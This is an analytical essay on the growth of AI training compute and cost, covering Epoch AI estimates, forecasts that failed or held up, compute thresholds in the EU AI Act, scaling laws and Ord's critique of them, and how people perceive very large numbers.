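The little that is known about GPT-6 Astra suggests slower growth. If training compute had kept growing fivefold a year after Grok 4, the largest run would have reached about 3 × 10^27 FLOP by September 2026. At 40 percent utilization, 100,000 Grace Blackwell chips would need just over a year to perform that much computation at 16-bit precision, or about six months at 8-bit. In three or four months at 16-bit precision, they would have performed at most 10^27 FLOP, twice Grok 4's total from fourteen months earlier. But OpenAI said it used more than 100,000 chips, so the true figure could be higher, and another company may have trained a larger model without disclosing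 it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's total computing power also grew about fourfold in each of 2024 and 2025, so the company was still gaining the capacity for larger runs.

### More chips, longer runs and faster chips

Epoch AI measured how fast the number of chips, their speed and the length of training runs grew from 2018 onward in models that were among the ten largest at release.

| Source of growth | Growth per year | 80 percent interval | Share of the total |
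|---|---|---|---|
| More chips | 1.69 times | 1.50 to 1.91 | 40% |
| Longer runs | 1.53 times | 1.37 to 1.71 | 33% |
| Faster chips | 1.41 times | 1.36 to 1.48 | 27% |

The shares come from the logarithms of the growth rates, because the factors multiply. Together, the three rates imply growth by a factor of about 3.6 a year, less than the 4.2 that Epoch AI measured directly for training compute. The results differ because developers disclose different figures for different models, so each rate is based on a different set of models. For the models with all three figures, the product grew by a factor of 4.3 a year.

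Utilization may also have risen by 1.1 times a year, but Epoch AI left it out because it had estimates for only 22 models. Among the five largest models at any time, the use of more chips accounted for 48 percent of the growth instead of 40 percent.

Longer training runs have contributed little to recent records in training compute. The runs for GPT-4, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3 all lasted roughly 80 to 100 days. Grok 3 was trained on four times as many chips as GPT-4, each 3.2 times as fast, in a slightly shorter run. These are only a few models, and GPT-4.5 may have taken as long as 165 days. Still, if runs have stopped getting longer, developers have already lost something that produced a third of past growth.

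### Why cost rises more slowly than compute

A dollar buys more computation each year. *Trends in AI* reports that the performance bought by the average dollar spent on AI chips has grown by 49 percent a year since 2023, after inflation. Dividing the growth in compute by this improvement gives the expected growth in cost:

5 ÷ 1.49 ≈ 3.4 times a year

Epoch AI reports that spending on training frontier models has grown by a factor of 3.5 per year. On a logarithmic scale, higher spending therefore accounts for about three-quarters of the growth in compute, and cheaper computation for the rest. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* likewise attributes most of the growth since 2010 to spending.

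This is only a rough check, because the compute trend starts in 2020 and the price trend in 2023, and the dashboard doesn't explain how the 3.5 was calculated. Chip performance per dollar also improves in jumps. It was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as Nvidia's Blackwell chips came to account for most new spending.

Cottier and colleagues found that amortized cost grew by a factor of only 2.4 a year. Much of the difference from Epoch AI's 3.5 comes from the 19 of their 41 models that ran on Google's TPU chips, for which they had only estimated prices. Without those models the growth rate rises to 3.0, with a 90 percent interval of 2.4 to 3.7, which includes Epoch AI's figure. Their sample also begins in late 2015 and covers every kind of AI, so it includes game-playing systems that cost more to train than the language models of the time.

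The records since GPT-3 fit the lower rate better. Rental cost rose from $4.6 million for GPT-3 to $490 million for Grok 4, growing by a factor of 2.5 a year, while compute grew by a factor of 4.2 a year. At a more typical utilization, GPT-3 would have cost $3 million, and cost growth from that starting point is a factor of 2.7 a year. A factor of 2.5 to 3 a year is probably a better guide than 3.5 to the cost of the most expensive run at any time.

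### How forecasts of compute and cost fared

OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, a 2018 analysis better known as "AI and Compute", found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, growing roughly tenfold each year. OpenAI thought the trend could continue for "several more years" if the economic incentive was strong enough, though it expected cost to limit growth eventually. Greg Brockman went further, telling a congressional committee that OpenAI expected the trend to continue for five more years, according to *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018).

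The trend broke almost immediately. AlphaGo Zero used about 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP in 2017, and GPT-3 used only twice as much nearly three years later. *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, an essay published after GPT-3's release, estimated that returning to the trend line would take a run with about 100 times GPT-3's compute, at a cost of $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion. The line reached about 9 × 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2021, a level that no known run passed until Grok 3 in 2025. By the time of Grok 4, the line was too high by a factor of about 1,000. OpenAI had drawn it through a period that ended with AlphaGo Zero, one of the two outliers that Epoch AI later excluded.

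Carey argued in July 2018 that the trend would become unaffordable within 3.5 to 10 years. He put the cost of AlphaGo Zero at about $10 million, including experiments, and expected costs to rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. At that rate, a company willing to spend $20 billion on one experiment could keep up for about four years, and the US government, with $200 billion, for five or six. The 10-year estimate allowed for much cheaper specialised chips. Carey called these upper limits, and the trend did end well within them, but long before anyone had spent such sums. GPT-3's final training run cost only $2 million to $5 million.

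In *AI and Compute*, Lohn and Musser (2022) extended OpenAI's trend line and estimated the cost from Google's cloud prices. On that trend, the cost of the largest training run would have passed that of finding the Higgs boson, $13.25 billion, in May 2023 and the whole of US GDP in June 2026. Even if the compute a dollar buys doubled every two years, the cost would pass GDP only 11 months later, in May 2027. They concluded that the trend would break within two or three years, if it hadn't already.

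They were right about that, but they also expected future progress to depend far more on efficiency than on "massive increases in compute usage". Compute kept growing by a factor of 4 to 5 a year, which is much slower than OpenAI's rate but still very fast. If training costs started at GPT-3's $4.6 million and grew tenfold a year, they would reach $4.6 trillion after six years. At 2.5 times a year, they would reach $1.1 billion, which a large company can afford.

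Lohn and Musser also thought that traffic between chips was arguably the main obstacle to larger models. Their example of a very complex run, Megatron-Turing NLG, used 4,480 chips. xAI used more than 20 times as many for Grok 3 about three years later.

Their guess for GPT-4 was much better, though partly by luck. They assumed it would have 17.5 trillion parameters, 100 times as many as GPT-3, and calculated that training it would take at least 450,000 petaflop-days, or 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP, and cost about $200 million. Epoch AI estimates that it took about half that compute, and the rental cost was about $60 million. But according to the leaks, GPT-4 has only a tenth as many parameters as they assumed. They had relied on a 2020 scaling law under which huge models trained on relatively little text made the best use of compute.

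Epoch AI's 2022 projection of training compute was too low. It started from a doubling time of six months and assumed that growth would gradually slow towards Moore's law, the historical pace set by improvements in chips. Its central figure for the largest model of 2025 was 8 × 10^25 FLOP, with a range of 2.1 × 10^25 to 1.4 × 10^26. Grok 4 used about six times the central figure, and even the lower estimate for Grok 3 is twice the top of the range. Grok 4 also came close to 5.1 × 10^26, the bottom of the range for 2030. Epoch AI had described these numbers as projections of past trends, not predictions, but the range was still far too narrow for a forecast three years ahead.

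The 2024 forecast by Cottier and colleagues has held up best. They started from GPT-4's amortized cost of $40 million in March 2023, assumed that costs would keep growing 2.4 times a year, and predicted a billion-dollar training run by the start of 2027. At that rate, the most expensive run would have cost about $300 million in July 2025. Grok 4 cost $335 million to $370 million at their rate of depreciation, slightly more than the forecast implied.

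As of early December 2026, no developer has confirmed a training run that expensive. The cost of training GPT-6 Astra may have reached $1 billion at rental prices, but amortized costs are usually about half of rental costs, so the forecast could still narrowly miss.

### Run length, chips, power and money

Developers cannot keep making training runs longer, because chips and methods improve while a run is in progress. Past a certain length, it is better to wait and start a shorter run on newer hardware. Epoch AI considers runs much longer than a year unlikely. If durations keep growing about 1.4 times a year, the largest runs would reach a year around 2029. Epoch AI gives two 90 percent intervals for that date, one from 2026 to 2036 and one from early 2028 to late 2030. It also cites an earlier calculation that runs over six months would be wasteful if progress were fast.

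To estimate how fast training compute would grow if training runs stopped getting longer, Epoch AI calculated how much compute each model's cluster could have supplied in one year. This amount grew by a factor of 3.2 a year, compared with 4.8 for actual training compute. Only 19 of the 42 models had known training durations, so the interval around the 3.2 estimate is wide, from 2.3 to 4.3.

Chip supply is growing even more slowly. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from roughly 6 times in 2023, according to Epoch AI. Growth may have slowed further, but the signs are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. The total stock has grown somewhat faster, about 3.3 times a year since 2022 by an earlier Epoch AI estimate.

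Training compute can grow faster than the supply of chips for a while if the largest runs use a rising share of them. That share is still small. Grok 4's cluster had 200,000 chips, little more than 1 percent of the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates were operating at the end of 2025. But developers also need chips for experiments and customers, and OpenAI and Anthropic together probably used 15 to 20 percent of the world's operating AI compute at that time. If their computing power quadruples each year while the world's triples, their share will double in about two and a half years and reach roughly 80 percent in five. After that, their computing power could grow only about as fast as the world's supply.

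The size of individual sites matters too, because training works best when the chips are close together. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site has grown 3.3 times a year since August 2024, doubling every seven months. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power capacity has grown 2.3 times a year since mid-2024, doubling every ten months. Both rates are well below 5 times a year, and the first is higher because newer chips do more computation per watt.

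The largest known site in November 2026, Colossus 2, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s. At 40 percent utilization, it could perform 5 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days, ten times the total used to train Grok 4. If the record grew fivefold each year from Grok 4, it would reach almost exactly that level in December 2026. The hardware to stay on the trend therefore exists, but a single run would need the entire site, and Anthropic rents part of it.

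Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. If nothing larger opens before then, the computing power of the largest site will have grown only a little over 2 times a year. A gigawatt site takes about two years to build, so companies must already be building most of the large sites they will use in 2028. They could also split a training run across several sites, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5, though the run would be somewhat slower.

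Combined capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle has grown about 70 percent a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI. With performance per dollar improving 49 percent a year, that spending can buy about 2.5 times as much new computing power each year as the year before (1.70 × 1.49), which matches the measured growth in chip sales. For supply to grow faster, spending would have to grow faster or chips would have to improve more quickly.

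The cash these companies generate from operations has grown only 23 percent a year. On those trends, their capital spending would exceed that cash around the third quarter of 2026. Oracle had already passed that point, while Microsoft would not reach it until 2028. The companies remain profitable, but to keep raising their capital spending they will have to draw down savings, borrow or sell shares. The Next Web (2026) reported that Amazon's free cash flow, the money left after capital spending, had fallen from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion in a year.

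Lenders have supplied the difference so far. Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind data centres and chips for Anthropic and concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit. But Broadcom, which helps make Google's TPUs, guaranteed $30 billion of a $34.5 billion loan for chips. Lenders charged 5.75 percent on most of the guaranteed debt and 8.5 percent on the rest, which also ranked lower for repayment. Lending on this scale depends partly on how much more debt suppliers can guarantee.

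If training runs stopped getting longer and the largest run stopped taking a bigger share of the world's chips, training compute would grow about 2.5-fold a year, compared with about fivefold a year since 2020. A tenfold increase would then take 2.5 years instead of 1.4.

### What growth does to a fixed legal threshold

GPT-4's training compute was twice the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and Grok 4's was 50 times the threshold. At a growth rate of 5 times a year, the compute of the largest training run increases tenfold in about 17 months, but it took 23 months from GPT-4's release until Grok 3 passed 10^26 FLOP.

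The number of models above a fixed compute threshold grows quickly once the largest training runs have passed it. In May 2025, Epoch AI projected how much compute the largest future runs would use and assumed that other models would trail them by about the same ratios as in the past. It expected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

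| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest cluster in 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| Models above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 | about 10 | about 30 | about 80 |
| Models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

These counts cover only models with their own pre-training run, so DeepSeek-V3 and R1 count as one model. A regulator that counted every released version would get a higher total. The projection for 2027 is also hard to check because most developers likely to have trained such models do not publish their training compute.

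A fixed compute threshold also gets cheaper to reach. At GPT-4's rental cost per operation, 10^25 FLOP cost about $29 million. On H100s rented at $2 an hour and run at 40 percent utilization, the same amount of compute costs $14 million. If performance per dollar keeps improving by 49 percent a year, the cost will fall to $1.4 million in just under six years, and a rule that applied to a few very rich companies in 2023 will also cover many small ones.

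Epoch AI concludes that regulators will have to cope with many more models or raise the threshold over time. A fixed threshold makes sense if a model above 10^25 FLOP is equally risky however many others there are. If the law is meant for the few most advanced developers, it makes sense to raise the threshold, but regulators then have to decide how fast. A threshold that started at 10^25 FLOP in March 2023 and rose 5 times a year would now be about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, more than any known training run has used. If it had risen only in line with the largest known run, it would be 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP.

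## What each tenfold increase in compute buys

On H100s rented at $2 an hour, raising a training run from 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP adds about $13 million to its cost, and raising one from 10^26 to 10^27 adds about $1.3 billion. Researchers still treat the two steps as equal because a model's improvement depends on the ratio of new compute to old, and hardly at all on the difference. An extra 10^25 FLOP makes a run of 10^24 eleven times larger but a run of 10^26 only 10 percent larger.

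The apparent benefit of a tenfold increase in compute depends on the measure. Such an increase cuts a large model's total prediction error by about 2 percent, but it has added about 12 percentage points to scores on a hard science test.

### The 2020 scaling law

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token. Its prediction error, or loss, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, averaged over text it has not seen. A loss of 2.3 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of 10 percent. A loss of zero would mean it was certain and right every time.

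Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers with up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that loss follows a power law in compute:

loss = (constant ÷ compute)^0.050

The constant depends on how the text is split into tokens, but the exponent determines how much extra compute reduces loss. Ten times the compute multiplies loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, a fall of 11 percent. Doubling the compute cuts loss by 3.4 percent. Halving the loss takes 2^20 times the compute, or about a million times.

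The last figure is sensitive to the exponent. Kaplan and colleagues got 0.050 after adjusting for the inefficient batch sizes they had used. With their unadjusted exponent of 0.057, halving the loss would take about 190,000 times the compute.

The 0.050 law predicts that the 260,000-fold growth in compute from GPT-2 to Grok 4 would cut loss by 46 percent. But Kaplan and colleagues did not expect the law to hold that far, because text is partly unpredictable and loss must level off above zero. They also found that their formulas for compute and for data contradict each other at around 10,000 petaflop-days, or 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP, give or take a factor of ten. Beyond that, the compute formula predicts a lower loss than the recommended amount of text would allow. GPT-3's training compute was within a factor of three of this limit, and GPT-4's was about 24 times the limit. The million-fold figure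 therefore describes small models from 2020 and is a poor guide to today's frontier models.

### A floor under the error

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted a formula that includes the floor:

loss = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, which even an ideal predictor would have because human writing isn't fully predictable. The second term is the error from the model's limited size, and the third is the error from its limited training.

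Under this formula, the best use of extra compute is to increase parameters and tokens at about the same rate, so ten times the compute means roughly three times as many of each. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended 5.5 times the parameters and only 1.8 times the tokens for the same increase. Hoffmann and colleagues tested their advice by training Chinchilla with the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher, but with 70 billion parameters instead of 280 billion and more than four times the text. Chinchilla beat Gopher by over 7 percentage points on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

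The constants in the original fit were slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from the colours in a published chart and found that the fitting procedure had stopped too early. Their fit gives E = 1.82, α = 0.35 and β = 0.37.

If a developer balances parameters and tokens optimally, the sum of the two reducible terms is proportional to compute raised to the power of −αβ ÷ (α + β), or about −0.18. Ten times the compute removes 34 percent of this reducible error, and halving the error takes about 50 times the compute. With the original constants, ten times the compute removes 30 percent, and halving the error takes about 90 times the compute. The table applies the new fit to runs of increasing size.

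| Training compute (FLOP) | Reducible error | Total loss | Fall in total loss from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | 0.49 | 2.31 | |
| 10^22 | 0.32 | 2.14 | 7% |
| 10^23 | 0.21 | 2.03 | 5% |
| 10^24 | 0.14 | 1.96 | 4% |
| 10^25 | 0.09 | 1.91 | 2% |
| 10^26 | 0.06 | 1.88 | 2% |

Compared with the 2020 law, the reducible error falls much faster and the total error much more slowly. The model at the top of the table typically assigns the correct token a probability of 10 percent, and the model at the bottom assigns it 15 percent. An ideal predictor would assign it 16 percent.

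More may be left to gain than the new fit implies, because the floor is uncertain. The original fit put it at 1.69, which is 0.12 lower, and that difference is larger than all the reducible error the new fit leaves at 10^25 FLOP. The models used in the fit also had at most about 16 billion parameters, so the lower rows are long extrapolations.

### Ord's scaling paradox

The philosopher Toby Ord argues that these laws are evidence of poor returns, and that the usual way of plotting them obscures this. His essay *The Scaling Paradox* (Forethought, 2025) starts with a chart that OpenAI published for its reasoning model o1, in which accuracy on competition mathematics rises in a straight line as compute increases. The compute axis is logarithmic, so each equal gain in accuracy requires multiplying compute by the same factor. Computer scientists usually consider a method close to brute force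 if it needs exponentially more compute for linear gains.

The charts in the 2020 paper use logarithmic scales on both axes and are cropped so that each line runs from corner to corner, which would make any power law look the same. The axes show that compute spans many orders of magnitude, while loss spans only about half of one. Ord defines accuracy as one divided by loss. The compute required then grows as the 20th power of accuracy, the data as the 11th and the parameters as the 13th.

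In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he called this "a pretty bad scaling relationship". He said the industry had used a million times the compute to halve the error once, and would need another millionfold increase to halve it again. At Grok 4's cost per operation, a training run a million times larger would cost about $490 trillion, several times the yearly output of the world economy.

Ord's arithmetic is right, but he gets the 20th power by measuring error from zero, which no model can reach. Measured from the Chinchilla floor, compute still grows steeply, as roughly the 6th power of accuracy. Ord also correctly points out that Chinchilla's total loss falls even more slowly than a power law, as the table shows. Which measure is better depends on whether the last bit of reducible error matters. Kaplan and colleagues suspected that it does. They suggested that distance from the floor would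 be the more meaningful measure, and that even a small decrease in it might significantly improve quality.

Ord cites an estimate that algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a given result by a factor of three each year. He gives this progress little weight because it lowers the constant in front of the formula without changing the exponent. But a constant that falls threefold every year falls about 59,000-fold in a decade, enough to offset a great deal of exponential growth in the compute required. It is unknown whether the exponent stays the same, because researchers have too little data to test whether efficiency improves faster at larger scales.

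Ord's complaint is about progress per dollar; he does not deny that progress over time has been fast. He thinks the scaling laws impressed Dario Amodei and others because there was so much room to increase spending. A big company could afford even a training run thousands of times larger than any before it, and a system that could do half of all human work would repay almost any training bill.

Lu (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from the engineering side in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*. If each gain takes a multiple of the previous compute, hardware, algorithms and systems must keep getting more efficient, or the burden will become too great for progress to continue.

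### Altman's logarithm

Sam Altman described the same returns as good news in *Three Observations*, a February 2025 essay. He wrote that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it", where the resources are mainly training compute, data and inference compute. He added that a developer can apparently spend any amount of money and get continuous, predictable gains.

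Ord and Altman agree that each equal step requires multiplying resources by the same factor, but they disagree about how valuable each step is. Altman's claim is hard to test as stated because intelligence has no natural unit. If intelligence were measured by loss, the claim would be false at the frontier, where each tenfold increase in compute reduces loss by only about two-thirds as much as the one before. The claim can hold only if smaller and smaller improvements in prediction produce equal improvements in skill.

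Kaplan and colleagues warned in 2020 that smooth changes in loss could hide apparently sudden changes in ability, and that researchers still had to check whether lower loss improved performance on useful tasks. A small fall in average loss can matter a lot if it comes from the few tokens that decide whether a proof or a program works, but very little if the model has only become better at predicting boilerplate.

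Test scores give some support to a logarithmic relationship between compute and performance. Denain's *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* found that models trained with less than 10^24 FLOP mostly did no better than chance on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Above that level, scores rose by about 12 percentage points for every tenfold increase in compute. On the hardest questions in MATH, a set of competition problems, the gain was about 17 points, with much more scatter. Neither trend can continue for long, because scores cannot exceed 100 percent. Newer models also did better than older ones trained with the same compute.

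### Nine points for ten times the compute

Epoch AI built its capabilities index because individual tests can't measure further progress once models score near the maximum. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Each model is given a capability and each benchmark a difficulty. The expected score is an S-shaped function of the difference between the two, and is 50 percent when they are equal. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

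To isolate the effect of compute, Ho and colleagues compared models within each of three Llama families, whose members differ in size but share a training recipe. Converted to index points, their results show an average gain of about 9 points for each tenfold increase in compute, with a range of 7 to 11 across the three families. On WinoGrande, a common-sense test they used to set the scale, a gain of 9 index points would raise a score of 50 percent to 60 percent, but a score of 90 percent only to 93 percent.

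This agrees with the logarithmic relationship Altman described, but Ho and colleagues assumed a straight line and had only four models in each family. For another check, the next table combines scores that Epoch AI published in September 2026 with compute figures from developers and outside estimates.

| Comparison | Change in training compute | Change in index | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|
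| Llama 2, 7B to 70B | 10 times | +15.2 | Little |
| Llama 3.1, 8B to 70B | 9 times | +10.1 | Little |
| Llama 3.1, 70B to 405B | 6 times | +3.5 | Little |
| GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 | 3 to 27 times | +11.4 | Two years of better methods |
| Llama 3.1 405B to DeepSeek-V3 | 11 times less | +4.2 | Developer, design and data |
| DeepSeek-V3 to Grok 3 | 140 times | +6.0 | Developer, design and data |
| DeepSeek-V3 to DeepSeek-R1 | Undisclosed | +6.6 | Reinforcement learning and longer answers |
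| Grok 3 to Grok 4 | About the same | +7.8 | Reinforcement learning and longer answers |

The top three rows are the cleanest. Scaled to a factor of ten, they give about 15, 11 and 5 points. This decline might mean that returns diminish even on a logarithmic scale, but it might also be noise, because the 90 percent intervals for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 (120 to 127) and the largest model (125 to 131) overlap. Ho and colleagues also found a lower return in the Llama 3.1 family, but they could not explain it and trusted that result less than the others.

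In the other rows, the effect of compute is hard to find. DeepSeek-V3 scored higher than Llama 3.1 405B with a small fraction of the compute. Scores for Meta's three 70-billion-parameter models of 2024, Llama 3, 3.1 and 3.3, rose from 122.6 to 127.4 within eight months, which is more than the gain from 70 to 405 billion parameters.

Ho and colleagues estimate that better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability about sixfold a year. The range runs from no improvement to fiftyfold, and most of the uncertainty is about how much compute itself improves capability. Better methods must account for more of the progress since 2023 if a tenfold increase in compute adds 7 points than if it adds 11.

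The central estimates suggest that models would still gain about 9 index points a year if spending on the largest runs stopped growing. Chip performance per dollar improves by a factor of 1.49 a year and methods by a factor of 6, which together are equivalent to nearly a tenfold increase in compute. In practice the gain would probably be smaller, because finding better methods also takes a lot of compute.

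### Six points a year, then fourteen

Epoch AI finds that the best score on the index rose 6 points a year among non-reasoning models, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Since the first reasoning models in September 2024, it has risen 14 points a year. These rates depend on how the record is divided. An earlier Epoch AI analysis split it by date, at April 2024, and found a rise of about 8 points a year before then and 15 after.

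If each tenfold increase in training compute adds 9 points, fivefold annual growth would add about 6 points a year. That is close to the index's actual rise before reasoning models, but the match is largely a coincidence and doesn't show that compute explains all of that progress. The fivefold trend describes the largest training runs, and many of the models that set index records were not among them. Epoch AI estimates from benchmark results that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each used less than twice GPT-4's training compute.

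Larger training runs are not the main reason reasoning models have improved. Gaining 14 points a year from larger runs alone would require multiplying training compute by about 33 each year, and no known series of runs has grown anywhere near that fast. GPT-5 scored 12 points higher than GPT-4.5 while probably using less training compute.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared how well eight curves fit four measures of AI progress. On three of them, the best fit was a one-time jump when reasoning models arrived, followed by progress two to three times as fast as before. The report does not attribute the change to any single cause, because developers increased reinforcement learning, written reasoning and inference compute within the same few months.

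The three measures on which progress sped up mostly test mathematics and programming, where software can check answers and reinforcement learning works best. The fourth, based on a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives models five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not trained for. It also had few scores from before reasoning models, so a real change might have gone unnoticed. Still, 14 points a year probably overstates progress on work that is hard to check.

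### What reinforcement learning adds

DeepSeek-R1 is DeepSeek-V3 with added reinforcement learning, so the 6.6-point gap between them is a fairly direct measure of what that stage added. At 9 points per tenfold increase in compute, pre-training would have needed about 5 times the compute for the same gain. The 7.8-point gap between Grok 3 and Grok 4 corresponds to about 7 times the compute. Both multiples are roughly in line with Epoch AI's estimate that reasoning training can replace a tenfold increase in pre-training compute.

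These figures measure the gain from the first large amount of reinforcement learning, and further increases may add less. If xAI used as many chip-hours on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as it reported for Grok 3, it used about 200 million. DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 chips could supply about 1.5 million in a month. If R1 took roughly that many, xAI used more than a hundred times as many chip-hours for an only slightly larger gain. This suggests steeply diminishing returns, but the comparison is weak because the two companies started from different models and used different methods, and the version of Grok 3 in the index may already have had some reinforcement learning.

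*The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026) summarizes essays in which Ord reaches the same view by different reasoning. He concludes that reinforcement learning scales much worse than either pre-training or inference. In pre-training, the model gets a correction on every token, whereas in reinforcement learning it may write thousands of tokens before getting a single score. By Ord's estimate, an hour of reinforcement learning can teach a model between a thousand and a million times less than an hour of pre-training.

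He also argues that most of the recent gains in reasoning come from using more compute each time a model answers. A reasoning model's index score therefore reflects inference compute as well as training, and the customer pays for the inference with every request. This is consistent with Altman's formula, which includes inference compute among the resources, but it means the score overstates the gain from the training run.

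In February 2026, Ord expected a slight slowdown that year and an appreciable one from 2027. No slowdown was clear by mid-August, when the best index score was 162.5, 2 points below the trend line and well within the normal scatter. On 5 November, Epoch AI still estimated the pace at 14 points a year.

### Does the value grow faster than the cost?

Altman also claimed that the economic and social value of linearly increasing intelligence is "super-exponential in nature", so he saw no reason for exponential growth in investment to stop. Ord allows for a milder version. If revenue rises faster than compute, he writes, each extra dollar invested earns more than the last, which would explain why a few companies invest as much as they can.

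METR measures a model's capability by the length of the tasks it can complete half the time, counted in human working time. Ho and colleagues found that index scores track this measure. By their formula, the index gain from a tenfold increase in compute corresponds to tasks about four times as long. That seems a much larger improvement than an 11 percent cut in error, but the formula was also fitted to reasoning models, so it may overstate the gain from pre-training.

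In a simple valuation by Ben West, a commenter in the discussion thread, people earn a constant hourly wage, so a task four times as long is worth four times as much, which does not cover the cost of ten times the compute. West thought this too simple. It also leaves out volume, since a company pays for training once and can then sell the model's work millions of times.

OpenAI has published charts in which its compute and revenue both triple every year, suggesting that compute drives revenue. Ord was sceptical, partly because the match was so close. It would mean that revenue grows in direct proportion to compute, with an exponent of 1.0 compared with 0.05 in the scaling law for loss, and that this exponent stayed the same while OpenAI moved from pre-training to reasoning. He thought it more likely that revenue determined how much compute the company could afford.

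The figures in Anthropic's prospectus are a better test. Quarterly revenue grew about 12-fold in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while spending on compute and infrastructure grew fivefold. But revenue growth was not super-exponential, because the growth rate did not keep rising. Revenue multiplied by about 2.5 in each of the first two quarters of 2026 and by 1.5 in the third.

Between September 2025 and June 2026, Anthropic's best score on the index rose by about 16 points. At 9 points per tenfold increase in compute, larger training runs alone would have needed about 50 times the compute to achieve that, and revenue grew by far less. Anthropic could afford the improvement because most of it came from something cheaper than a larger run.

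## Why new records seem less remarkable

Most records for training compute and spending since 2019 have been large multiples of earlier ones, yet many people find each new record less remarkable than the last. A testable version of this claim is that when compute or spending rises by the same factor twice, the second rise surprises people less.

It is not obvious why new records should seem less remarkable. Each tenfold rise in cost adds ten times as many dollars as the one before, so people who judge by dollars added should find it ten times as impressive, and people who judge by ratio should find it just as impressive. Surprise can fade only if people lose their feel for ratios as the numbers grow, if something besides the numbers matters, or if the steps were not all tenfold.

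Three psychological effects are easy to confuse. Compression is the tendency for large quantities to feel closer together than they are. Exponential growth bias is the tendency to underestimate how fast something grows when it keeps multiplying. Habituation is the weakening of a response to something that keeps happening. Compression and habituation would both make new records less striking. Exponential growth bias should, at least at first sight, make them more striking, because people who expect too little growth are repeatedly surprised.

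### Do equal ratios feel equal?

The best-known evidence that people have a sense of ratios comes from *Log or Linear?*, a 2008 study by Dehaene, Izard and colleagues. They studied the Mundurucu, an Amazonian people with few number words and little schooling. Thirty-three adults and children saw a line on a screen with one dot at the left end and ten dots at the right. They then saw other quantities as dots, or heard them as tones or words, and pointed to where each belonged on the line. The two practice trials used only the ends of the line, so participants had no practice spacing the numbers in between.

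On average they put 3 or 4 in the middle, where a person with a Western education would put 5 or 6. This is what a logarithmic sense of number would produce, because the ratio of 3.2 to 1 is the same as the ratio of 10 to 3.2. American adults spaced number words evenly, but they squeezed the larger quantities together when they judged 10 to 100 dots, which are hard to count. Dehaene and colleagues suggest that everyone may keep a logarithmic sense for very large numbers and for prices.

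That would cover AI spending, but the experiment stopped at 100 dots, and where people place a number on a line doesn't show how much it surprises them. *Money counts*, a study of how people picture sums of money, also mentions a long-running objection that people may solve such tasks by reasoning about proportions, in which case a curved pattern of answers need not come from a curved sense of number.

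The way a number is written also affects how people judge its size. In *Knowledge on the line*, Chesney and Matthews (2013) found that adults gave logarithmic-looking answers for ranges they normally handle well when the numbers were in unfamiliar formats. Training compute is normally written in scientific notation, which most people rarely see. A reader who easily compares 315 with 21,000 may have no sense of the same ratio between 3.15 × 10^23 and 2.1 × 10^25, the totals for GPT-3 and GPT-4.

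### Thousand, million, billion

Landy (2013), in *Estimating Large Numbers*, tested numbers closer to the size of AI budgets. American adults placed the numbers on a line, and about half spaced them correctly. Nearly all the others put a million about halfway between a thousand and a billion, although it belongs only a thousandth of the way along. They spaced numbers evenly within each half, as if "thousand", "million", "billion" and "trillion" were equal steps apart.

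Nautilus' *How to Understand Extreme Numbers* puts this group at about 35 percent of participants, though the samples were small. Many in the group treated 980 million and 2 billion as nearly identical. Writing out the zeros did not help, and Landy's unpublished work suggests that powers of ten cause even more confusion.

The table applies the three ways of judging to costs from GPT-2 onward. The first three rows use the rental cost of single training runs, and the last row uses OpenAI's computing bill for a whole year. The right-hand column shows how far each cost increase would move someone up Landy's ladder, as a share of the distance between two rungs.

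| Rise in cost | Dollars added | Ratio | Share of a rung |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 to GPT-3 | $4.6 million | 107 times | 96% |
| GPT-3 to GPT-4 | $55 million | 13 times | 6% |
| GPT-4 to Grok 4 | $430 million | 8 times | 43% |
| OpenAI's yearly bill, 2024 to the 2026 plan | $43 billion | 7 times | 4% |

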